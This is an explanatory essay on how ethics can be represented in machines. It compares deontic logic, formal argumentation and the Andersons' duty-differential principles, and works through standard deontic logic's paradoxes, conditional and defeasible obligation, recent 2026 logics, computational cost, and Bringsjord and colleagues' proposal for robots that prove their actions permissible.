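# Deontic logic, formal argumentation and simple principles as ways to represent ethics in machines

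## What a robot needs from a representation of ethics

Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines' own behaviour toward people ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics mostly concerns what people do with machines. *Computational Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes the field as bringing moral philosophy into an agent's decision-making, so both philosophers and computer scientists work on it. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched eight library databases and followed up the related work, but found only 49 papers describing 48 machines in enough detail to count as implementations.

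A designer who wants a robot to act on ethical guidance has to write that guidance down in some form. The three main candidates are deontic logic, formal argumentation and simple principles. Deontic logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, and a robot that uses it derives its obligations from premises. Formal argumentation represents arguments and the attacks between them, and computes which arguments can be accepted together. The third form is much simpler; it scores how far each of two actions satisfies or violates each duty on a short list, subtracts one action's scores from the other's, and checks the differences against fixed thresholds. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed this form, and they call the comparison rule a principle.

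### Acceptable by design, or by a code the machine holds

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, ranks four kinds of ethical agent. The lowest is the ethical impact agent, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Next is the implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount, checks the account first and often caps the daily withdrawal. The machine behaves well in a sense because its engineers did the moral thinking, but nothing inside it represents honesty or prudence. The third kind, the explicit ethical agent, can pick out the ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. The highest is the full ethical agent, which has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are his prime examples.

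Moor thinks robot builders should aim for explicit ethical agents. Such a robot would act *from* ethical principles and not only *according to* them, which resembles Kant's distinction between acting from duty and merely doing what duty requires. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. A program with enough special cases starts to look like one that applies a rule. At the extremes, though, the difference matters in practice, because built-in reflexes cover only the situations the engineers foresaw, whereas a robot can apply a general rule to a situation nobody listed, and people can read the rule and object to it.

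Explicit ethical rules can be bad, and people may well need to object to them, but writing the rules out makes their faults easier to find. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots consult written laws before acting, and the first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Moor points out that a robot bound by this law might have to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm to other people.

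The same distinction has come back in research on large language models, which people now use as moral advisors. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests mostly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. But a model can also produce the reasons as outputs. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) discusses what researchers call the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer. The models may still be rather good at moral reasoning. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that they do much better when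 researchers ask them to write the marking scheme for a moral problem, the task that human experts had, than when researchers mark their open-ended answers. Even so, a good score does not give a designer a rule to read, as explicit guidance is supposed to do.

A related worry is that a designer who trains an agent by assigning numerical rewards to outcomes leans, perhaps without meaning to, toward consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes adding an explicit theory of moral reasons to such an agent, following the philosopher John Horty's formal account of how reasons support decisions.

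### The jobs a representation may have to do

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, imagine an eldercare robot called ETHEL in an assisted living facility. It charges its batteries, makes the rounds of the residents, fetches a book for one of them and alerts a nurse for another. When it reminds a resident to take a medication, he is deep in conversation and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts this. By the time it reminds him again, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medication. He ignores the robot, so it tells a nurse.

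The Andersons treat choosing an action as the first job of a representation of ethics. ETHEL ranks every action available to it at a given moment, including recharging, and performs the highest-ranked one. The Andersons hold that even the choice between staying awake and sleeping has an ethical side, since staying awake uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

Ruling actions out is less demanding than ranking them. A filter passes or blocks each action that another part of the robot proposes. The Andersons think this is not enough, because correct behaviour includes helping people, and a robot could avoid every forbidden act by doing nothing. Tolmeijer and colleagues similarly argue that when a machine does not act because ethicists disagree, that decision also has a moral dimension. But a filter can block every available action if all of them are dreadful, whereas a ranking still puts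 one first and needs a separate test of permissibility to show that it is unacceptable. Deontic logic can state positive obligations as well as prohibitions, so it can do more than filter actions.

The representation must also handle conflicts between duties. In both of ETHEL's encounters with the same resident, his wishes conflict with his welfare, but the right action differs because more is at stake the second time. A representation with a fixed ranking would get the first encounter wrong if it put welfare above autonomy, and the second wrong if it put autonomy above welfare.

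People will also want to know why the robot told the nurse. Anderson and Anderson hold that a principle can supply the answer, because one can find the part that favoured the chosen action and trace it back to the judged cases behind it. But in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018), they and the logician Beishui Liao concede that the existing version of the Andersons' agent could not explain its choices, because too much of its knowledge was implicit. They therefore added formal argumentation to it. They cite older research on expert systems, which found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation did, such as a trace of the program's steps.

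Finally, the representation should let people check the system before it works with patients. The great attraction of logic is that people can use it to prove, from the written code, that the robot will never take an impermissible action. Such a proof covers every case that its premises describe, but it is only as reliable as those premises. People can also test the system against real judgements. The Andersons propose an "Ethical Turing Test", which gives an ethicist and the machine the same dilemmas and counts how often their answers match, though this doesn't show how the machine would answer other dilemmas.

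### Ross's prima facie duties

The duties in ETHEL's list come from a theory by the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), set out chiefly in *The Right and the Good*. Ross thought that Kant and the utilitarians made moral life too simple. Kant allowed no exceptions to rules such as the one against lying, and the utilitarians recognised only one basic obligation, to produce as much good as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he ended up with five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return services, to promote the general good, and not to harm others.

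Ross called these prima facie duties. A prima facie duty binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross regretted the phrase because it suggests something that only looks like a duty at first sight, whereas he meant a real consideration that counts for or against an act. Suppose someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee comes across an accident on the way and can give life-saving first aid. The promise still counts in favour of going to the café, but the victims' need counts for more, so the actual duty, which Ross called duty proper, is to stay and help. In general, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

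Ross offered some general guidance on finding that balance, for example that not harming people is weightier than doing them good, but he denied that there are general rules for estimating the relative stringency of duties. He also didn't think one could simply add up the good. If keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good and breaking it would produce 101 for James, Ross held that one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger gap could justify breaking it. John Rawls later complained that a theory is "but half a conception" if it has a list of principles but no method for weighing them.

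Rawls's complaint is more serious for an engineer than for a philosopher, because a program needs a procedure, while a thoughtful person can look at the accident and judge. Anderson and Anderson accept Ross's framework and try to supply the procedure by learning a decision principle from cases on which ethicists agree. They also adapt the list of duties to the domain, using three for medication reminders: minimise harm, maximise benefit and maximise respect for autonomy. Respect for autonomy is standard in medical ethics but is not one of Ross's five duties.

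### A few notions from logic

A *proposition* is something true or false, such as "the patient has refused the medication". If r stands for this proposition and n for "the robot notifies the overseer", then ¬n means that the robot does not notify the overseer, and r → n means that if the patient has refused, the robot notifies the overseer. A *rule of inference* permits a new line when earlier lines have the right form. The most familiar rule, modus ponens, goes from r and r → n to n. A *proof* is a finite list of lines, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. A computer can check a proof line by line without understanding what the lines mean.

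A set of premises is *consistent* if no one can prove a contradiction from it, meaning a proposition together with its denial. Consistency matters for a robot's ethical code because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. One could prove from an inconsistent code that the robot should notify the overseer, and also that it should throw the pills away.

*Quantifiers* are the words "every" and "some" in their logical use. They let one sentence cover many cases, and their order affects its meaning. "For every refusal there is some overseer who hears of it" allows the overseer to be a different nurse on each shift, but "there is some overseer who hears of every refusal" requires the same nurse to hear of them all.

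### One refusal written three ways

A patient refuses a medication, and missing the dose would do some harm. The robot can notify an overseer or leave the matter alone.

The duty to prevent harm can be written as r → O n, where r means "the patient has refused", n means "the robot notifies" and O means "it is obligatory that". The patient has refused, so by modus ponens the robot ought to notify. This doesn't imply that it will, since agents can fail in their obligations. Respect for autonomy can be written as r → O ¬n, so the robot also ought *not* to notify. These obligations cannot both hold in standard deontic logic, the basic system, where "obligatory" means true in all ideal situations. The designer has to repair the code, perhaps by adding a condition h for "missing this dose would harm the patient". When r is true, the robot then ought to notify if h is true and ought not to if h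 is false.

Formal argumentation can represent both sides of the conflict without changing either. One argument is for notifying, because the missed dose would harm the patient, and the other is against it, because the patient is entitled to refuse. Each attacks the other, so without further arguments, a cautious rule of acceptance accepts neither, while a bolder one allows either but not both. A third argument can resolve the conflict, for instance that the right to refuse is not decisive when the harm is this great. It attacks the argument against notifying, and since nothing attacks it, the argument for notifying is accepted.

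The Andersons represent the case with numbers. Each action has a duty vector, a list of whole numbers that measure how far the action satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) each duty. A duty differential is one action's vector minus the other's.

| | Minimise harm | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | 1 | -1 |
| Do not notify | -1 | 1 |
| Differential | 2 | -2 |

So notifying scores (1, -1) and not notifying scores (-1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives a differential of (2, -2). One clause of the Andersons' medication principle makes notifying preferable whenever its differential on minimising harm is at least 1. Here that value is 2, so the robot notifies. Subtracting in the opposite order gives (-2, 2), which does not satisfy the clause.

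The scores in each vector add up to zero, so a robot that only totalled them would have a tie. The threshold puts harm ahead of autonomy, and it reflects a judgement that people made about cases like this one. The condition h has the same role in the deontic version, as does the extra argument in the argumentation version.

If somebody has to supply that judgement anyway, the dispute is over whether a robot needs deontic logic or formal argumentation to choose well, or only a principle that compares duty differentials. Anderson and Anderson take the existing logical systems as evidence that ethics is computable, but hold that these are too general to provide the principles a robot needs. Liao and colleagues did not change how the agent chooses among its actions. They introduced argumentation mainly to justify the choice, along with a way to handle contradictory perceptions. They also say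 that a chain of deductions will remain opaque to some people, even if others find it transparent. Work on the richer forms continues. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents a deontic logic in which an agent's obligations depend on how desirable and how likely the outcomes of its actions are, and *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) extends the argumentative approach. Defenders of these forms need to show decisions that a comparison of duty differentials gets wrong or cannot express. If the comparison leaves out only things like a proof or a readable justification, the Andersons still need to show that these are not part of the choice itself.

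## Deontic logic and the puzzles that made it more complex

A designer who writes "the robot notifies the overseer" into a robot's code as a plain proposition n has only described an event. If the robot then notifies nobody, the code contradicts the facts, and ordinary logic cannot express that the robot broke a rule. In deontic logic, O n ("it is obligatory that n") is consistent with ¬n, and the two together describe a violation.

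The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926, but according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, his system made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started afresh in 1951 with a system modelled on the logic of necessity and possibility. Standard deontic logic (SDL) is a tidier descendant of von Wright's system.

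### Standard deontic logic

SDL adds the operator O to propositional logic. Permission and prohibition follow by definition: "it is permitted that p" (P p) means ¬O¬p, and "it is forbidden that p" means O¬p. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives these axioms and rules:

| Name | Axiom or rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Tautologies | Every truth of propositional logic | Ordinary logic still holds |
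| K | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If "if p then q" ought to hold, and p ought to hold, so ought q |
| D | Op → ¬O¬p | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |
| Modus ponens | From p and p → q, infer q | As in ordinary logic |
| Necessitation | If p is a theorem, so is Op | Logical truths ought to be true |

The arrow is weaker than the English "if". The formula p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. Logicians accept necessitation because it makes SDL a member of a well-studied family of logics whose results they can reuse, though few defend it on its merits.

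These principles also give a rule that logicians often call inheritance. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K with modus ponens then gives Op → Oq. Anything that logically follows from an obligatory proposition is therefore also obligatory. This rule causes much of the trouble in the puzzles below.

The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, a model specifies which worlds are acceptable relative to that world. Op is true at a world if p is true in *all* the worlds acceptable relative to it, and Pp is true if p is true in at least one of them. Axiom D holds because there must always be at least one acceptable world. If Op and O¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in that acceptable world.

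A world need not be acceptable relative to itself. Suppose the robot notifies the overseer in every acceptable world but not in ours. Then On and ¬n are both true in our world, so Op → p is not a theorem. Neither is p → Pp, because forbidden things happen.

Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found a way to do without a separate operator for obligation. If d stands for "all normative demands are met", Op can be defined as "necessarily, if d then p". Everything provable in SDL is still provable if d is possible, and so is the principle that whatever is obligatory is possible. A code that obliges a robot to do the impossible is therefore inconsistent.

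SDL makes fewer distinctions than ordinary moral talk. "You can skip the exercise class, but you ought to go" is sensible advice, yet its natural translation, P¬p ∧ Op, is a contradiction. SDL also cannot mark an action as beyond the call of duty. It can only classify volunteering for a dangerous rescue as neither obligatory nor forbidden, the same category as choosing a blue shirt.

### The surgeon who does not operate

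In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. A medical version has the same form:

1. Jones ought to operate.
2. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he will.
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. Jones does not operate.

The rule against telling the patient is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one that applies only if someone has violated another obligation. Much of practical morality has this form, including duties to apologize, compensate people and limit damage.

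Let s stand for "Jones operates" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he will". The most direct translation into SDL leads to a contradiction:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Os | Premise |
| 2 | O(s → t) | Premise |
| 3 | ¬s → O¬t | Premise |
| 4 | ¬s | Premise |
| 5 | O(s → t) → (Os → Ot) | Axiom K |
| 6 | Os → Ot | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | Ot | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 6 |
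| 8 | O¬t | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Ot → ¬O¬t | Axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O¬t | Modus ponens, lines 7 and 9 |
| 11 | O¬t ∧ ¬O¬t | Lines 8 and 10 |

A robot that reasoned from these premises could therefore prove that it ought to do anything at all. This would happen after something had gone wrong, just when the robot needed guidance.

The translation puts the O outside the conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3, but making the two lines uniform creates a different problem. In English none of the four sentences follows from the others, and a good translation should preserve that. If the contrary-to-duty rule becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from Os by inheritance. So does O(¬s → t), which means the rule no longer gives any guidance about what to do if Jones does not operate. If instead the rule about telling becomes s → Ot, it follows from ¬s alone, since a conditional with a false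 "if" part is true.

Another quick fix is to give up axiom D and accept that obligations can conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* raises three objections. First, one can still derive both Ot and O¬t, although the four sentences do not seem to put Jones in a dilemma. Second, these two obligations give O(t ∧ ¬t), and then by inheritance everything is both obligatory and forbidden. The third objection is the "pragmatic oddity" that Os and O¬t together give O(s ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to operate without telling the patient, which nobody who accepted the four sentences would accept.

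### The letter, the robbery and the gentle murder

Inheritance produces odd results even when nobody has broken a rule. Suppose Jones ought to mail a letter. "Jones mails the letter" (m) logically implies "Jones mails the letter or burns it" (m ∨ b), so Om gives O(m ∨ b), an obligation that Jones could fulfil by burning the letter. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross, who wrote about prima facie duties) posed this puzzle in 1941. The usual defence is that burning the letter still violates the duty to mail it, so an agent that meets all its obligations will never burn it. This defence is weaker if the agent has already missed the post, because burning the letter then satisfies one more obligation than leaving it on the table.

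Permissions have a similar problem. If a nurse tells a robot that it may recharge in the hall or in the storeroom, people take both places to be allowed. This inference is not valid in SDL, and adding it as an axiom would make any single permission permit everything. Inheritance already gives P p → P(p ∨ q), and the new axiom would then give P q for any q.

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan puzzle (1958) starts from the claim that Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith". If we write the claim as O(h ∧ r), then inheritance gives O(r), because h ∧ r implies r. But O(r) means that someone ought to have robbed Smith. A natural response is to keep the robbery outside the operator and write r → O(h).

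James Forrester's gentle murder puzzle (1984) shows that this response can fail. Doe ought not to kill his mother (O¬k). If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently (k → Og). He does kill her (k). The condition is already outside the operator, so modus ponens gives Og. But killing her gently implies killing her, so inheritance gives Ok, which contradicts O¬k by axiom D. A care robot could easily need the rule "if you must do this bad thing, do it in the least harmful way".

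### Conditional obligation

The most popular repair treats "q ought to be, given p" as a basic notion, written O(q|p), instead of building it from O and the arrow. In 1969 Bengt Hansson gave it a meaning by ranking worlds from better to worse. O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Something is unconditionally obligatory if it holds in all the best worlds overall.

This handles Jones well. We can rank the worlds where he operates and tells the patient first, those where he does neither second, and those where he does only one of the two last. Then he operates in the best worlds, tells the patient in the best worlds where he operates, and does not tell in the best worlds where he does not operate. These three claims are consistent with the fact that he does not operate, and none of the four follows from the others. Ranking no killing above gentle killing, and gentle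 killing above brutal killing, resolves the gentle murder puzzle in the same way. The approach also resolves the Good Samaritan puzzle, since Jones ought to help *given* the robbery, while the best worlds overall contain no robbery. It does not resolve Ross's letter puzzle, because any world where Jones mails the letter is still one where he mails it or burns it.

The difficulty is getting from a conditional obligation to something an agent should do. There are two tempting inferences:

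- *Factual detachment*: p is true and O(q|p), so Oq.
- *Deontic detachment*: p is obligatory and O(q|p), so Oq.

Accepting both brings back the contradiction, since deontic detachment implies that Jones ought to inform the patient and factual detachment implies that he ought not to. Hansson's ranking rules out factual detachment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what such conditionals are for if nobody can ever detach the obligation from its condition. But if factual detachment had no limits, the mere fact that Doe is going to kill his mother would make it obligatory that he kill her gently, even though he could still refrain from killing her. Many logicians therefore compromise and detach Oq only when p is *settled*, meaning that nobody can now prevent it.

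Some logicians keep factual detachment but change the conditional, reading "if" as "if it were the case that". The contrary-to-duty sentences are then consistent, at least if both rules have the O inside the conditional, but the pragmatic oddity returns. The linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed a different reading, in which an "if" clause narrows the set of worlds that "ought" ranks. Her account supports much the same inferences as Hansson's operator but, unlike his, explains how the sentence gets its meaning from its parts.

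### Agents and times

O applies to states of affairs, whereas a designer mostly wants to know what a particular robot should do. Logicians therefore add an operator, [r]p, for "the robot sees to it that p". Logics with this operator are called STIT logics, from "seeing to it that". Asimov's first law shows why the operator is useful. If p is harm to a human being, the law's ban on injuring people has the form O¬[r]p, which requires only that the robot not bring the harm about. The clause about inaction comes much closer to O[r]¬p, which requires the robot to make sure that no harm occurs, whoever would otherwise cause it, and so could send it around the world to prevent harm. The operator also helps with the Good Samaritan puzzle, since a designer can state Jones's duty as what he must see to and treat the robbery as a circumstance.

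In 2001 John Horty used a gamble to argue against the view that an agent ought to do something whenever it ought to be the case that the agent does it. An agent has $5 and can keep it, or stake it and end up with either $10 or nothing. The best world is the one in which the agent wins, so the agent gambles in every best world, and the view implies that it ought to gamble. But without information about the odds, there is no reason to recommend gambling. Horty's alternative compares whole actions across the ways things might turn out. It gives no obligation here, because gambling is better than keeping the money if the agent wins and worse if it loses. Researchers later used a logic of this kind for simulated hospital robots.

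Representing agency in deontic logic does not remove every contrary-to-duty puzzle, because some arise even when nobody in particular has to act. For example, suppose there ought to be no bed in the corridor, but if there is one, there ought to be a warning sign.

Adding time helps in many cases. Suppose someone promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and ought to apologise on Saturday if she does not. Until Friday has passed, she ought to keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for. If she breaks it, she ought to apologise afterwards. These obligations do not conflict because they hold at different times. The surgeon is a harder case, since he would tell the patient before the operation. At that moment he can still operate, so under a logic that counts a duty as breached only once the breach is settled, he ought to operate and to inform the patient. This advice is right if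 he will follow all of it, but if he informs the patient and then fails to operate, he brings about one of the worst outcomes.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) tried to settle such cases with two operators, one for ideal and one for actual obligations. Actual obligations depend on what is fixed, given what the agents have decided to do. If you have decided to break your promise, you ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. Their system avoids both the contradiction and the pragmatic oddity. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it makes obligations too easy to escape, because you can lose an actual obligation just by intending not to meet it, even though you could still change your mind. This matters in practice for a robot, whose planner should not be able to cancel a duty by adopting a plan that ignores it.

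### Rules that give way

Conflicts between duties require a different change to standard deontic logic (SDL). Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch ought to be at the café at noon. If her child starts choking, she ought to be on the way to the hospital at noon. In SDL these obligations are inconsistent because she cannot do both, even though helping her child clearly matters more.

Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* treats such obligations as default rules with priorities. A default applies when its condition holds, unless a stronger default whose condition also holds supports an incompatible conclusion. Here both conditions hold and the rule about the child is stronger, so the lunch rule does not apply. If neither rule were stronger, there would be two acceptable sets of conclusions, one with lunch and one with the hospital. A cautious reasoner would accept only what is in both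 sets, while a bolder one would accept both obligations but keep them in separate sets, so the conflict would not make everything obligatory. This is much closer to W. D. Ross's view of duty than SDL is, but Horty's approach needs someone to supply the priorities, and Ross denied that there was any general ranking of duties.

van der Torre and Tan stop the spread of a conflict in another way, by fixing the order of the inferences. If a robot ought to ring or visit, and ought not to ring, it seems right to infer that it ought to visit. But suppose it ought to ring and also ought not to ring. One can weaken "ought to ring" to "ought to ring or set off the fire alarm", combine this with "ought not to ring", and conclude that it ought to set off the fire alarm. Van der Torre and Tan allow obligations to be combined only in a first phase and weakened only in a second. The good inference still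 goes through, while the bad one needs a weakening before a combination and fails.

Defeasible rules are less suited to broken duties. *Session 3*, a set of logic seminar notes from Ruhr University Bochum, requires a deontic logic to distinguish exceptions from violations. A robot that ought not to wake sleeping patients does nothing wrong by waking them in a fire, because the rule has an exception. But the rule against killing still applies to a person who kills, and the killer is accountable for breaking it. Daniel Bonevac's defeasible treatment of the promise case (1998) removes the contradiction, since it still follows that the promise-breaker ought to apologise, but no longer that she ought not to. The duty to keep the promise remains a premise, but the duty not to apologise, which used to follow from it, disappears instead of counting as violated.

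### Norms as instructions

An older doubt is whether norms can have a logic at all. In logic, one sentence follows from another when the truth of the second guarantees the truth of the first. But "close the door" is neither true nor false, and many philosophers have thought the same of norms. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out the resulting dilemma in 1937. If norms are neither true nor false, there should be no logic of norms, yet some norms plainly seem to follow from others.

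In 2000, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre proposed input/output logic, which represents norms without having to treat them as true or false. A norm is a pair (a, x), which works like an instruction to require x given a. In the simplest version, one finds every pair whose first part follows from the facts, collects the second parts, and adds whatever follows from those.

For the surgeon, the pairs are (⊤, s), (s, t) and (¬s, ¬t), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. With the input ¬s, the output is s and ¬t, or operating without telling the patient, which is the pragmatic oddity again. Makinson and van der Torre therefore added the constraint that as many norms as possible are kept, provided that their output is consistent with the facts. Since s conflicts with ¬s, the norm (⊤, s) drops out and the output is ¬t. Jones should not tell the patient, which is the right advice once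 it is settled that he will not operate. Recording his failure as well requires comparing this output with the unconstrained one. A rule that only ranked the remaining options would also have to choose between telling and not telling, but it would have no separate way to record the breach.

### Two systems from 2026

Recent logics combine several of these repairs. In Cignarale's logic, each world has a number that measures its desirability, and an agent considers some set of worlds possible. The expected deontic value of an action is the average desirability of the worlds the agent would consider possible after it. The formula O(α|φ), whose first argument here is an action α, is true if φ would hold after α and no available alternative has a higher expected deontic value.

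Cignarale tests the logic on the Miners' Puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made famous in 2010. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. The rescuers can block one shaft against a flood, which saves all ten if they choose correctly and none if they don't. If they block neither, nine survive. It seems right to block neither. But if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, ordinary logic implies that the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B. Considering only the best worlds doesn't avoid this conclusion, because in all of them the rescuers block the correct shaft.

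If desirability is the number of lives saved, blocking shaft A has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5, and so does blocking shaft B. Blocking neither has a value of 9, so it is obligatory. This calculation assumes that the agent considers all worlds equally likely. If the rescuers were 95% sure that the miners were in shaft A, blocking it would save 9.5 miners on average and would be the better choice. However, the logic does not yet include probabilities, which Cignarale leaves to future work.

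A second example is closer to the work of a care robot. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but never if the patient is allergic to it. The second works 40% of the time in either case. The patient is allergic to the first drug, which Alice's colleague Bethany knows but Alice does not. From Alice's point of view the first drug is worth 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. If she knew about the allergy, the values would be 0 and 40. One can then derive that Bethany ought to tell her. Few of the older systems can express this kind of obligation, because it depends on what one agent knows about another agent's knowledge.

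Cignarale proves the logic complete by translating every formula with the new operator into one without it, but one axiom in the translation is too strong as printed. It makes "the agent ought to do α, given not-φ" equivalent to "α is possible, and it is not the case that the agent ought to do α, given φ". If φ is a contradiction, the right-hand side is true of any possible action, so the axiom implies that the rescuers ought to block shaft A whenever they can. Adding the condition that α has the highest expected value repairs the axiom.

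Ross might not recognise this as a logic of duty, because an agent that maximises one number would break a promise to gain a single extra unit of good, unless the designer had already built the importance of promises into the numbers.

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) is about how obligations begin and end. The situation calculus is a language for reasoning about change, in which a situation is a history of actions. Its main difficulty is the frame problem, which is how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The standard solution gives one axiom for each changeable property, stating exactly which actions make it true or false. Kalala and colleagues write such an axiom for the relation that picks out the acceptable situations.

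In their running example, an agent walks to a door, which creates no obligation. Unlocking the door obliges the agent to get it locked again. Locking it fulfils that obligation and creates a new one, to notify the manager. They state a theorem that certain actions create obligations, which persist until fulfilled. They also extend regression, a technique that turns a question about obligations after a series of actions into one about the starting situation.

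The rule for ending obligations looks wrong. After the agent discharges a duty, the axiom keeps only acceptable situations in which the required thing is false. Whatever holds in all acceptable situations is obligatory, so notifying the manager would make it obligatory that the manager has not been notified. One acceptable situation without the notification would be enough to end the duty. In this system, obligations also end only when they are fulfilled, but a robot's duty to give a medication should lapse when the doctor cancels the prescription. Kalala and colleagues intend the system for robots and contracts but leave contrary-to-duty obligations to future work, 63 years after Chisholm's paper.

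### What the reasoning costs

A robot has to draw its conclusions in time to act on them. A computer can always determine whether a formula is a theorem of SDL, but Richard Ladner's results from 1977 imply that this problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length. All known methods for solving such problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

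The worst cases depend on obligations about obligations, such as O(Op → p). None of the puzzles above contains any. Without such nesting, checking whether a code is consistent is NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic. Joseph Halpern showed this for closely related logics in 1995. It holds because a model needs only one acceptable world for each statement in the code that something is not obligatory, or one world if there are no such statements. Programs for propositional logic routinely handle very large inputs, so computing time is unlikely to keep anyone from using plain SDL.

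Adding quantifiers makes deontic logic undecidable. A sentence like "Every patient who refuses a medication has some overseer who ought to hear of it" needs first-order logic, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a theorem. Their result also applies to first-order deontic logic, which includes ordinary first-order logic. Ordinary first-order logic is decidable if all predicates apply to one thing at a time, like "is a patient", but Saul Kripke showed in 1962 that it becomes undecidable even with this restriction once one adds an operator for necessity, and his argument carries over to O.

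A program can still search through proofs and will eventually find one if it exists. If there is none, the search may never end. A robot that treats an action as permitted when it cannot prove that the action is forbidden may therefore never conclude that the action is permitted. On a ward with twenty patients, the designer can avoid this by replacing "every patient" with a list of twenty names, but the formulas become much longer. A designer who keeps the quantifiers has to set a time limit and decide beforehand what the robot does when the time runs out.

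## The case for robots that prove their actions permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose that a robot perform only actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. If a robot were instead allowed to do anything it had not proved forbidden, it could take any action its code did not cover.

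The three, who worked at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, were replying to predictions that AI would inevitably produce powerful robots that behave immorally. They wanted people to know in advance, for reasons stated in plain English, that a hospital robot would follow the code its overseers had chosen. The robot must therefore take only permissible actions, and it must perform every relevant obligatory action unless ties or conflicts between actions prevent this.

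### From a code to a proof

People first choose an ethical code. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories and let overseers mix them, for example by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a strict prohibition for mercy killing. The code also needs specific rules that classify each medical procedure as permissible, forbidden or obligatory in a given context. Writing such a code is demanding because, in standard deontic logic, a code that lists only obligations lets the robot prove an action permissible only if those obligations require it. If such a code doesn't mention fetching a resident's book, the robot cannot prove that it may fetch the book.

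Someone then translates the code into formulas and adds a non-ethical description of the world. The general part of this description supplies vocabulary, such as "patient" and "medication", and truths such as that if moment A is later than moment B, and B is later than C, then A is later than C. The rest is specific to the place, such as the hospital's floor plan.

A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, works on all these formulas together. Bringsjord and colleagues want it to use natural deduction, which resembles how mathematicians reason: they suppose something, derive consequences and then drop the supposition. Many provers use resolution instead, but few people can read the proofs it produces. The robot's overseers need readable proofs because it hands them any case it cannot settle. It suspends its behaviour while they investigate with an interactive system, which lets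 them call on provers and programs that search for counterexamples.

Suspending action is a safe default only when waiting does no harm. If a robot stops halfway through resuscitating a patient, the patient may die before anyone reviews the case.

### Why proof?

Bringsjord and colleagues argue that ethicists already work in the way logic requires. Since Aristotle, they have stated theories and dilemmas in sentences and drawn conclusions from them. Utilitarians attach numbers to outcomes, but they still state in a sentence that an act is obligatory and defend that claim by argument. This fairly describes how people justify moral claims, but it doesn't settle what a robot should compute. The Andersons' rule, which uses numerical thresholds, can also be written as a sentence.

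The proposal also appeals to logic's record in computing. Computer science grew out of logic, and AI textbooks cover logic at length. Another practical reason to formalise a code in 2006 was that machines could not work directly with English. Language models can, but instructing one in English provides no proof of what it will do, so the case for formalising a code now depends mostly on the value of proof.

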